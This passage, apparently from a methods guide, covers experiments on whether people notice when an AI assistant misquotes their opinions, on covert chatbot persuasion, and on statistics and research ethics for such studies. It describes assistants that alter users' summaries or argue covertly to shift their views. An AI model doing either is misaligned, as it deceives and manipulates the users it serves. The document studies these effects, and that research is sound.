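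The 2011 review by Johansson and colleagues also describes an effect beyond a single answer, in choices between gambles. People chose, for instance, between a certain loss of £50 and a 45% chance of losing £100. They then saw their choices again, some reversed, and confirmed or rejected each one. Very few noticed the reversals. When the participants went through the gambles a third time, their willingness to take risks had shifted in the altered direction. Again, everything happened within one experiment.

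### A day, a week and two weeks later

The first test after a longer delay found no sign that the altered answers lasted. In experiments by Sagana and others, summarised by Stille and colleagues, witnesses to a filmed crime picked people out of photographs, saw some of their picks altered, and picked again 24 hours later. Only two of 37 people chose differently, and neither chose the altered photograph. But almost everyone had noticed the alterations, so few people had a false belief that could have lasted.

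The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from the Swedish tablet experiments of 2018. Strandberg and colleagues had participants rate the political statements again later in the first session and once more a week after it. Ratings of the altered statements had moved towards the altered answers by the end of the first session and were still closer to them a week later. This happened both when people had only restated their answers and when they had also argued for them, but the shift was considerably larger when they had argued. The second experiment showed the same pattern. In the symptom study by Merckelbach and colleagues, students who had missed the changes also gave the altered symptoms higher ratings at a retest.

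Taya and colleagues had participants rate the faces again 9 to 29 days after the first session, and the effect had gone. The figures for the three kinds of pair were almost identical. A sample of 25 people is too small to rule out a slight remaining shift, but the change between the two sessions was clear (p = 0.001).

These results don't necessarily conflict. Taya and colleagues waited about twice as long, and their participants typed a few words about strangers' faces instead of defending a political position. The number of items may also matter. Someone who rates twelve statements can probably remember a week later roughly where she put the slider at the end of the first session, and may put it there again, but hardly anyone could do that for 40 faces.

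Some changes of preference last much longer. Taya and colleagues cite research by Sharot and others in which choosing seemed to affect people's preferences for more than two years. That research concerned choices people believed they had made, with no switch to contradict them. After a switch, the person presumably still has their earlier taste and can return to it. The same would apply to a user who has put security first for twenty years and then approves one wrong summary. A user who had no settled view before reading the summary has no earlier view to return to, so the altered answer could last longer for her, even though it was easier to produce.

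### Four explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations of why an altered answer lasts, and these have different implications for an AI assistant. One is that people infer their attitudes from what they appear to have said. Strandberg and colleagues use this to explain the American voters who accepted a more moderate profile. In their view, the voters treated their survey answers as behaviour and worked out what kind of person would have given them. A user who reads that she puts freedom first would likewise conclude that she does. In the Swedish election study, people with lopsided altered scores changed their voting intentions more than people with nearly even ones (a correlation of .28). This fits the explanation, since a score of ten to two is stronger evidence about oneself than seven to five. But lopsided scores also tended to involve more altered answers, which gave people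 more chances to argue for the other side.

The second explanation is that people persuade themselves by giving reasons. The best evidence for this comes from the tablet experiments, in which people were randomly assigned to argue for an answer or only restate it. Arguing can't be the whole explanation, since people who only restated their answers also shifted. The experiments also don't show that the content of the arguments caused the shift. People who argue for an altered answer spend longer on it and commit to it more publicly, which could also make them remember it better or feel more bound by it. Researchers could separate these explanations by having another group talk about the altered answer for just as long without defending it, for example by explaining what the statement means.

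Taya and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because participants saw a face again only when they had to give a reason. The results do count against the simpler possibility that people came to like whichever face they had seen more of, because the time a face spent on screen during the explanation had almost no correlation with the change in ratings (.006).

The third explanation is that participants remember the altered form. A participant whose attitude hasn't changed may remember seeing 27 next to a statement and enter something close to 27 when it comes up again. Such copying cannot explain the final ratings of faces, since the altered photographs carried no number to copy. Memory is also a less likely explanation in Stille and colleagues' study than in the others because the later questions were new, although someone could still remember saying that the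 car was yellow. It is a serious possibility in the tablet experiments, where the statements and the scale stayed the same.

People may also want to look consistent to the researcher or to themselves. Johansson and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the later choices in all their experiments. They argue that it can't easily explain the shift in voting intentions, because participants had marked their intention on the same scale at the start. Anyone trying to look consistent had more reason to repeat that mark than to follow a score they could have dismissed as unrepresentative. About half of those the altered score didn't influence said they had ignored it because of their ideology or how they had voted before. However, those it did influence had just explained the score to the experimenter as their own, and may have felt more bound by that explanation than by their earlier mark.

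The effect's disappearance in Singapore fits both the memory and the consistency explanations quite well. After two weeks, people would have forgotten most of what the program had told them, and they gave their ratings at home with nobody watching. We would also expect this result if the swap had changed their preferences only temporarily, as in the decision experiments by Simon and others. A longer follow-up alone will therefore not separate the explanations.

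Researchers could usefully ask for another rating after the debriefing. Once they have explained that the "27" was never hers, a participant who had inferred her attitude from it should move back towards 80. A participant who was convinced by her own arguments has less reason to move back, because she still has those arguments. The comparison is imperfect because some people will move back out of embarrassment, but the extra rating takes less than a minute and could help researchers learn whether the correction works.

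### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant might also influence people's views over weeks of ordinary use, without misquoting them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used the same kind of chatbot, unmodified. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

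Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The result is a reason for caution about claims that assistants quietly change their users' politics. Experiments on AI persuasion usually assign people to discuss an issue with a chatbot, and Kalla argues that they overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force its users to discuss it. The same caution applies to the studies of opinionated writing assistants, which required participants to write about the subject of the assistant's opinion.

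The 0.034 is an average over everyone who received the modified chatbot, including people who seldom or never mentioned the policy, so it does not show that covert arguments are weak once people hear them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets gives it few openings to discuss economics. The open conversation guaranteed that people heard the arguments, and it came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects how much argument people heard and when they heard it, as well as whether the chatbot was open about its aim.

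The experiment also didn't test false feedback. The modified chatbot argued against people's views but didn't tell them that they had already expressed the opposite view. Participants could weigh its arguments as somebody else's and reject them without contradicting themselves. An altered summary may contain no argument. Any effect it has would come from people's mistaken belief about what they said, and they may then supply the arguments themselves. With a summary, the subject also comes up every time, because the user has asked the assistant to write about her.

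False feedback might last longer than ordinary persuasion for this reason, or it might disappear sooner because it gives people no new information about the issue. No experiment has compared the two over eight weeks. The closest design would be the protocol for altered summaries with a follow-up, since it includes openly labelled suggestions for comparison. Kalla's result is good evidence that an assistant that merely leans one way has little effect on most people's politics, but it doesn't show what happens when an assistant misquotes them.

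### When to ask again, and how

Three measurements would cover most of what the earlier studies leave open. The first should come at the end of the original session, because researchers need to know how large a shift was before they can say how much of it lasted. The second should come a week later, to allow comparison with the tablet experiments. The third should come after a month or more, which is long enough for people to have forgotten most of what the form said. In the study of witnesses' written statements, people noticed far fewer changes after about a month than after two days, which suggests that they no longer remembered their own words well. If participants' ratings are still closer to the altered answers after that long, memory of the altered form is less likely to explain the shift.

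| Time | What participants do, in this order |
|---|---|
| Same session, after a short unrelated task | Rate the original statements again on the same scale |
| One week | Answer new questions about the same values, rate the original statements, then say what they first answered |
| One month or more | Answer different new questions, make a choice with consequences, rate the original statements, say what they first answered, then answer the questions about noticing |

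The new questions make it harder for people to repeat a remembered number. For the statement about security and freedom, a follow-up could describe a town that wants cameras in every street to reduce burglary and ask participants whether they would vote for them. Researchers should first check, among people who have seen no summary, that those who rate security highly are more likely to vote for the cameras. If a new question has little to do with the original statement, answers to it would not shift even if the attitude had changed. The follow-up also repeats the original statements, because only they allow a comparison in points, but it places them after the new questions so that they don't remind people of the first form.

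Each measurement can also affect the next. Someone who enters 40 at the end of the first session may enter 40 a week later because she remembers doing so, which would make a brief shift look like a lasting one. Taya and colleagues raise the same concern about the two sets of ratings in the experiment with faces. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning some participants to skip the earlier measurements. If their answers after a month are closer to their original ones than the answers of people who rated the statements every time, the repeated ratings have helped the shift last.

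Asking participants whether they noticed a change suggests to them that something may have been wrong with the summary. Asking at the end of the first session therefore spoils the follow-up, but a month later many people will have forgotten what they noticed. Researchers can question and debrief a randomly chosen group on the first day and follow only the rest. The participants they follow will then go a month without learning that the assistant misquoted them, and the researchers have to justify that delay separately.

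### People who don't come back

Taya and colleagues lost 7 of their 32 participants in about two weeks, even though those who returned had a chance of winning a prize. Researchers running a longer study should expect to lose more and recruit accordingly. If 20% leave by the end of the first week and 15% of the rest leave by the end of the month, 68% are left, so ending with 100 people requires starting with about 147.

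Recruiting more people doesn't help if the people who leave differ between the groups. That may have happened in the Argentine web survey, which lost more people from the group with altered answers within a single sitting. Every group should therefore get the same payment, reminders and wording, and the invitation shouldn't mention the summary. Paying most of the money for completing the last measurement gives people a reason to stay.

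Dropout can also make a shift appear to fade when it hasn't. Suppose half of the participants moved 20 points towards the altered answers and half did not move, so the average shift in the first session is 10. If half of those who moved then drop out and everyone else returns, the average a month later will be about 7, even if no one has changed their answer since. Taya and colleagues avoided this by comparing the two sessions using only the 25 people who returned. That comparison is fair, but its result describes only people who return. A study should therefore also report how far those who left had moved in the first session, separately for each group, and show how the result would change if they had all gone back to their original answers or had all kept the altered ones.

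## Analysing the results

Wu's 50 annotators let 182 of 200 swapped responses pass without objecting, which is 91%. Another 50 people would probably have produced a slightly different figure, so a study should also give a range. Wu reports a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, using a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

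Here p is the share of swaps that people missed (0.91), n is the number of swaps (200), and z is 1.96, the value that gives a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable close to 0% or 100%. If nobody had objected to any of the 200 swaps, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that nobody ever objects. Wilson's formula would give 98.1% to 100%.

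### Several answers from each person

Both formulas assume that the 200 swaps were independent tests, but each person saw four of them, and someone who misses one swap is more likely to miss the next. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of altered answers per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one person's responses. If ρ is 0, a person's first response tells us nothing about the second. If ρ is 1, everyone catches all four or misses all four, and 200 swaps contain no more information than 50.

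With four swaps per participant and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between swaps from the same participant, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Dividing the 200 swaps by 1.6 gives an effective sample of 125. Wilson's formula then gives a wider interval, from 84.7% to 94.9%.

The true correlation may well be higher than 0.2. In Wu's study, 39 people missed all four swaps, compared with about 34 if the responses had been independent. The other 11 people made all 18 objections, and the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.44, depending on how many each of them made. At 0.44, the interval would run from about 83% to 95%. Wang and colleagues found clearer clustering with neutral faces. Of their 60 participants, 27 missed all three swaps and 8 caught all three, compared with about 17 and 2 if the responses had been independent. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.4.

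Part of this clustering may arise during the test. Taya and colleagues found that the number of swaps a person had already caught was the best predictor of whether they would catch the next one. They suggest that the first discovery makes people more vigilant, but it may also identify people who were observant from the start. Either way, the interval has to allow for the clustering. Researchers who don't want to assume a value for ρ can use a bootstrap, which resamples their data thousands of times to see how much the result varies. They should resample by person, keeping each person's answers together.

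### Suspicious or perceptive

A participant who objects to most altered lines may be good at spotting them, or she may object to a great many lines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every line gives the reader some sense that something is wrong, that altered lines give a stronger sense on average, and that she objects when the feeling passes her personal threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

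d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of altered lines that people object to, and F is the share of accurate lines they object to (false alarms). Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so Z(0.50) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well people distinguish altered lines from accurate ones, and c measures how reluctant they are to object.

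Suppose a group of people objects to 30% of altered lines and 5% of accurate ones. Z(0.30) is −0.52 and Z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.12. The table compares this group with two other invented groups.

| Group | Objections to altered lines | Objections to accurate lines | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| More suspicious | 53% | 15% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| More perceptive | 53% | 5% | 1.72 | 0.78 |

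The suspicious group catches far more alterations than the ordinary group because it objects more readily to any line, altered or accurate. It is no better at telling the two apart. If a study reported only objections to altered lines, readers could not distinguish the suspicious group from the perceptive group.

Counting correct responses doesn't solve the problem. If half the lines are altered, the ordinary group responds correctly to 62.5% and the suspicious group to 69%, although they are equally sensitive. For this reason, *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) recommends d′ and c over the proportion correct, and notes that few studies of manipulated face images use them.

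*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that warnings led people to notice alterations sooner, but not more often overall. Making people suspicious may therefore affect when they report an alteration more than whether they can detect it.

The main difficulty with d′ in these studies is that false alarms are rare. Taya and colleagues' participants objected to 27 of 160 swapped faces and to none of the 160 unaltered faces they explained. A false-alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers usually add half an objection to each count and one to each total, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 here. But the true false-alarm rate could be about 1.9%, since that rate would produce no objections in 160 trials about one time in twenty, and d′ would then be only about 1.1. An interval for d′ is therefore at least as important as an interval for the detection rate.

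It also matters when people gave the responses. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports a very high d′ of 2.73 for the photograph experiment, but this measures how well people picked out the altered pairs after learning about the manipulation. During the task, they let almost half of the swaps pass without objecting.

Each person sees only two altered lines, so their H can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and their individual d′ is not very informative. Researchers can instead estimate d′ for a whole group with a probit regression, which predicts the probability of an objection from whether the line was altered. They should count false alarms on the matching lines in the faithful control.

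### Comparing everyone, whether or not they noticed

People who missed the alteration are not comparable to the control group, so comparing only these two sets of people can't reliably show whether an altered summary changed opinions. This is true even though those who missed the alteration are the ones with a false belief about what they said, as an invented example shows.

| People | Share of the group | Average movement towards the altered answer |
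|---|---|---|
| Altered summary, did not notice | 60% | 12 points |
| Altered summary, noticed | 40% | 1 point |
| Altered summary, everyone | 100% | 7.6 points |
| Faithful control, everyone | 100% | 2 points |

The average for everyone who saw the altered summary is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.6 points. Subtracting the control group's drift of 2 leaves 5.6. This is the effect of assignment, meaning the average effect of being given the altered summary, whether or not people noticed. The comparison is fair because assignment was random.

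Subtracting the control group's average drift of 2 points from the 12 points among people who missed the alteration gives 10 points, which probably overstates the alteration's effect. People with weaker opinions tend to miss more alterations, and they probably also drift more without one. The control group includes both people who would have missed an alteration and people who would have noticed it, and researchers can't tell them apart to make a fairer comparison.

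Researchers can estimate the alteration's effect on people who missed it by dividing the effect of assignment by the share who missed it, which gives 5.6 ÷ 0.6 = 9.3 points. This is correct if the alteration had no effect on people who noticed it. Those people would then have moved 1 point after a faithful summary too. To account for the rest of the control group's drift, people who missed the alteration would have moved about 2.7 points on average after a faithful summary. They moved 12 points after the altered one, a difference of 9.3 points.

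That assumption can fail in both directions. Some people who notice an error may insist on their original view more strongly than before. Others may correct the line but find that the opposite position has a point. If e is the effect on those who noticed, then

effect on those who did not notice = (5.6 − 0.4 × e) ÷ 0.6.

If noticing moved people 1 point away from the altered line (e = −1), the estimated shift among those who did not notice is 10 points. If those who noticed still moved 3 points towards it (e = 3), the estimate is 7.3. When a study counts only objections, some of the 60% will have noticed and kept quiet, so the 9.3 points would describe people who did not object rather than people who did not notice.

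Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, advise caution about this kind of division because the experiment's data cannot confirm the assumption. They also show how to calculate the range of effects that the data allow without it. In the example, the average drift of the controls who would have missed the alteration must lie between the average for the 60% of controls who drifted least and the average for the 60% who drifted most. If the controls' drift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, those averages are −7.7 and 11.7. The effect on people who did not notice could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 19.7 points, a range so wide that it is hardly worth reporting. The 5.6 points should be the main result, and the 9.3 a secondary one with its assumption stated.

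The choice of comparison makes a large difference in real data too. In the first Swedish tablet experiment, Strandberg and colleagues found that by the end of the session ratings had moved 12.8 points further towards the opposite side for altered statements than for unaltered ones. The difference between accepted and corrected alterations was 21.6 points. A week later, the two figures were 4.6 and 13.3, so 36% of the effect persisted by the first comparison and 62% by the second. The first is more trustworthy because the tablet selected statements to alter at random, while the second depends on which answers people corrected, and they tended to correct those they were surest of.

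Selecting people by something that happened after the experiment began is a common mistake. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had dropped people on this basis or adjusted for a post-treatment variable. The resulting error can be of any size and in either direction. For example, a survey experiment on support for using nuclear weapons dropped everyone who failed a question about what they had read. When Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment and included everyone, the evidence for the original conclusion was stronger.

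Dropping people for failing an attention check is safe if they took the check before the program assigned them to a group. If they took it afterwards, equal failure rates do not make dropping them safe, since different kinds of people may fail in each group.

### Effects on people who seem not to have noticed

Another selection problem arises when researchers claim that people reacted to an alteration without being aware of it, perhaps because confidence dropped or pupils widened among those who said nothing. Some of those people will have noticed, because no measure of noticing is perfect. Suppose confidence falls by 14 points in everyone who notices and stays the same in everyone else. If 10 of the 70 people who said nothing had noticed, average confidence in that group falls by 2 points, which the researchers might mistake for unconscious detection.

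*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) uses 200 simulated people to demonstrate the problem. Their awareness and performance scores both came from a single underlying quantity plus random error, so the simulation contained no separate unconscious process. The average performance score was 101. Among people whose awareness score was zero or lower, it was still 64, well above the chance level of zero. Many of these people had some awareness but scored low because of random error. The problem gets worse as the measure of awareness becomes less reliable. If researchers classified people by tossing a coin, the "unaware" group would perform just as well as everyone else.

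Some participants who don't object to the altered account may still have noticed the changes. Researchers could estimate how many with a second, independent measure, such as a later question asking which lines were wrong. The estimate will be rough, but it is better than assuming that nobody who stayed silent noticed.

### Planning for people, not answers

Because answers from the same person are related, researchers should plan a study by the number of people it needs. To compare the average movement in two groups, they can use

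n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, δ (delta) is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of people's average movement. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. If each person has m altered answers, the movement of a single answer has a standard deviation of s, and ρ is now the correlation between the movements of one person's answers, then

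σ² = s² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m.

The table assumes that s is 20 points, ρ is 0.2 and δ is 5.6 points, as in the example above.

| Altered answers per person | People needed per group | People per group if researchers wrongly treat answers as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 8 | 60 | 25 |

Each altered answer added per participant reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before. Even with unlimited altered answers, the study would need about 40 people per group, and participants would become suspicious long before there were enough altered answers to bring the sample close to that size.

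The protocol for altered summaries needs more than about 120 people per group if its main purpose is to compare a false "You said" with an openly labelled suggestion. The difference between those two conditions is probably smaller than the difference between the false "You said" and the faithful control. If it is half as large, the study needs four times as many people, or about 480 per group, not counting dropouts.

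Estimating a detection rate also takes more people than one might expect. An interval of ±5 percentage points requires about 270 people in the altered group if the rate is around 50%, each person sees two altered lines, and the correlation between a person's two responses is 0.4.

Simulation is the most flexible way to choose a sample size for a complicated design. Before their second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues simulated data using the effects, the variation between people and the correction rates from their first. They found that 240 participants would give a better than 95% chance of detecting the effect of arguing for an accepted answer. They recruited 264 and ended with 232. Effects from a first study are often overestimates, so it is wise to repeat the simulation with an effect half as large.

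### Statements are a sample too

A study of four political statements may provide little evidence about other statements, even if it includes a thousand people. One of the four might be hard to understand, or concern something few participants care about. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argues that researchers should treat the items in a study as a sample from all those they could have used, just as they treat the participants as a sample of people.

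A mixed model can do this:

yᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁Aᵢ + pᵢ + sⱼ + tⱼAᵢ + eᵢⱼ

In this equation, yᵢⱼ is how far person i moved on statement j. Aᵢ is 1 if the person saw an altered summary and 0 if they saw a faithful one. b₀ is the control group's average drift, and b₁ is the average effect of the altered summary, the main quantity of interest. The next three terms allow for people who move more than others (pᵢ), statements on which everyone moves more (sⱼ), and statements for which the alteration is especially effective (tⱼ). eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. Strandberg and colleagues' models allowed for differences between people but not between statements, so their results are most certain for the four statements they altered.

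The standard error, which measures how much b₁ would vary from study to study, is roughly

standard error = √(2σ²/n + τ²/k)

where k is the number of statements and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the alteration's effect from one statement to another. Suppose τ is 4 points and the other values are as before, with two altered answers per person.

| People per group | Statements in the pool | Standard error |
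|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 120 | 40 | 2.1 |

Using 40 statements instead of four improves the estimate as much as recruiting more than eight times as many people. If the conclusion is meant to cover statements in general, a study with four statements and 120 people per group has about a 50% chance of detecting a 5.6-point effect, not the planned 80%.

The program can give each participant a random twelve of the 40 statements and alter two of those. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* recommends a similar approach for studies with many items, and cites simulations in which small effects required more than 100 items. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* points out that a replication should use new statements, because reusing the old ones would also repeat any peculiarities they had.

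Not everyone accepts that items are like a random sample. Researchers usually write them or pick them by hand, and no list exists of all possible value statements. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose items carefully to rule out other explanations for a result, rather than to represent the items left out. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* adds that averaging over items can hide such explanations, and proposes showing the result for each item. This is good advice whether or not items are treated as a random sample. If people missed 90% of the reversals of one statement and 30% of the others, researchers would need to check that statement's wording before drawing conclusions about choice blindness.

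### What to register in advance

Researchers can often get the result they hoped for by choosing among reasonable analyses after seeing the data. Preregistration, publishing a dated plan before data collection starts, lets readers see such choices.

The analysis plan should first specify which responses count as noticing, who will score them and how the scorers will settle disagreements. In the study of warnings, participants noticed 18.9% of the alterations at the time, but 60.9% if later reports count as well. The plan should also specify whether the rate is the share of alterations noticed or the share of people who noticed at least one. In the Swedish election study by Hall and colleagues, participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, but 53% corrected at least one.

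The plan should also list every reason for excluding someone. Preferably, these should be things that happen before the summary appears, such as a failed attention check or too few firm ratings. People who notice the alteration should stay in. Before analysing changes in memory, Stille and colleagues removed eight of their 54 participants for voicing suspicion, so their result covers only people who voiced no suspicion. People can also be excluded for technical failures, but the researchers should decide each case without knowing the person's group or answers.

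The plan should name one primary outcome for each question. For noticing, this could be the share of altered lines that people confirm without changing them, compared with the same share for accurate lines. For opinions, it could be the average shift in opinion by the end of the first session, compared between everyone assigned to the altered summary and everyone assigned to the faithful one. Confidence, response times, reasons and later measurements can be secondary outcomes. The plan should also fix the number of participants, so that researchers aren't tempted to stop recruiting when the result looks good.

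### What readers need to know

To judge a study of this kind, a reader needs at least the following.

1. How many people started in each group, how many finished, and how many the researchers excluded, with reasons.
2. The exact wording of the original and altered statements, how far the altered answers moved, how long after the original answers people saw them, and whether people could look back at what they had written.
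3. The rule for noticing, who applied it, and how well the scorers agreed.
4. The number of alterations per person, the share that people missed, and how many people missed all, some or none, with an interval that allows for several answers from one person.
5. How often people objected to accurate lines.
6. The average movement in every group, including everyone assigned to it, before any division into those who noticed and those who did not.
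7. The results for each statement, and for the first alteration each person saw.
8. The date and contents of the preregistration, and every departure from it.

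## Limits on deceiving people in these studies

Participants who know that the assistant will misquote them will look for the misquotation. In the online study that Vogel describes, a warning more than halved the share of swaps that people missed. Researchers who want to learn what people overlook in ordinary use therefore can't tell participants about the alteration in advance. But participants can't consent to something they haven't been told about, and in this case it is a false statement about themselves that they may come to believe.

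Telling her the truth afterwards also does some harm, because she learns that she approved the opposite of her own opinion and perhaps argued for it. Psychologists call such an unwelcome discovery inflicted insight. The best-known example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which many participants learned that they would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In a later survey of former participants, 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part. Learning that one overlooked a wrong line in a summary is far milder, so this harm is probably small for most people, and the false belief is the more serious problem.

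### What the rules allow

Members of the American Psychological Association must follow its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Under Standard 8.07, they may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 also requires them to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have.

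These deadlines would allow a follow-up a month after the altered summary, since data collection would still be going on. Under the association's 1982 principles, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, an investigator who postpones the explanation "incurs a special responsibility to monitor the research" and to make sure that participants come to no harm. That is still a good rule for a study that leaves people misinformed about their own answers for a month.

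US federal law also includes the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an institutional review board normally has to approve such a study, and the researchers have to tell participants its purpose, procedures and risks. A test with altered summaries can't meet all of these requirements, but the rule provides two alternatives.

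One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which frees a study from most of the rule's requirements. The table applies the exemption's conditions to the protocol for altered summaries. The conditions come from *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

| Condition | Does the protocol meet it? |
|---|---|
| Participants are adults who agree in advance to take part | Yes, if the researchers check ages |
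| Participants agree in advance that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes | Only if the consent form tells them so |
| The intervention is brief, harmless and painless | Probably, since the chat takes a few minutes |
| It is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact | Arguable |
| The researchers have no reason to expect offence or embarrassment | Depends on the statements |
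| The data are written or spoken responses, or recordings | Yes |
| The data are anonymous, or disclosure would not damage participants, or a board has checked the privacy protections | Depends on the statements and on how the researchers store the answers |

The fourth condition is harder to meet in a study with a follow-up. Researchers who ask people back after a month because they suspect the altered answer lasts can hardly claim that it has no lasting effect. They would have to argue instead that the effect is not significant or not adverse.

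In a recommendation published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017), a federal advisory committee took a "brief" intervention to mean one lasting no more than a few hours on a single day, not counting later questionnaires. In one example that passes, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will explain some aspects of the study only at the end. They don't know that their bill was randomly assigned to suggest a tip or not. In an example that fails, students agree to a study with undisclosed aims and then use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team always rejects them. The committee expected many students to feel ashamed and humiliated, both at the time and when they learned the truth.

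An altered ranking of security and freedom seems closer to the tip than to the rejection. But some universities set stricter limits. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) rules out the exemption if researchers mislead people about anything that may upset them, and requires that the missing information be unlikely to affect their willingness to take part. Researchers can check the second requirement by describing the whole study to other people from the same pool and asking whether they would have agreed to it. The answers may be too favourable, because most people in the face experiment expected to notice a switch, and people who are sure they would catch the altered line have little reason to object to it.

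The other way is to ask a review board to waive or alter the consent requirements. The board can do this only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must also give participants the missing information afterwards. A board that alters consent may let researchers leave out the study's purpose, but not information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. If a reasonable person would want to know that the assistant will misquote them, the researchers need a full waiver.

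"Minimal risk" means a risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Under this definition, a test of altered summaries becomes easier to approve as assistants misquote people more often. This is odd, because a harm doesn't become acceptable to inflict on purpose just because it is common.

The exemption may soon widen. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* announced that the department was considering a revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions for certain low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. בליזובסקי (2026) reported in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, an Israeli science news article from October, that the department had not given full wording for the new exemptions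 and had acknowledged that some studies would receive less oversight. The conditions above apply until HHS issues a final rule.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than experiments. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

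The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university could build an assistant for this test without breaching the ban. It also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company that altered summaries in a product already on sale would therefore have to comply with Article 5. Altering a line about security and freedom and correcting it ten minutes later probably wouldn't cause significant harm, but altering someone's account of her symptoms might.

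### Why the truth may not undo the effect

All these rules rely on debriefing to undo the effects of deception. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard tested whether it does. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenter gave them false scores, high for some and low for others. The experimenter then explained that the scores were fake and had been assigned at random. Participants who had received high scores still rated their own performance and ability higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs.

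People probably keep believing a withdrawn result because they explained it to themselves as soon as they heard it. A woman who is told she is good at spotting real notes may remember that friends often confide in her. After the experimenter withdraws the score, that memory still seems to her to show that she is perceptive.

An assistant that asks for reasons encourages this. The participant who explained why she put freedom first may have thought of a government that misused its powers, and that example is no less persuasive once she learns that the summary was false. In the Swedish tablet experiments, altered answers had a stronger effect when participants argued for them.

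In a second experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave some participants a fuller debriefing, which explained how people hold on to false impressions and why this might happen to them. This generally removed the participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves, while the ordinary debriefing did not.

There are reasons to expect a debriefing to work better after an altered summary than it did in the 1975 experiments. People in those experiments had no other evidence of how well they had done, whereas a participant who has put security first for twenty years has plenty of evidence about her opinion, and the researchers can show her what she answered. Someone who had hardly thought about the question before is more like the people with the notes. If the assistant instead leaned towards a randomly chosen side, there is no original answer to show. The researchers can only tell the participant that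 the side was chosen at random and let her hear the best case for the other.

Choice blindness studies offer little direct evidence on whether people keep an altered preference after the deception is explained. Wu gave his annotators a written explanation before they received the code confirming they had finished. They could withdraw their data and still be paid, but nobody did, which suggests that the deception didn't upset them much. However, Wu doesn't report asking them to choose between the same responses again after the explanation, so we don't know whether anyone still preferred the response they had originally rejected.

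### Repairing the damage

The following procedure takes perhaps ten minutes. It starts once the participant has answered the last question about whether she noticed anything.

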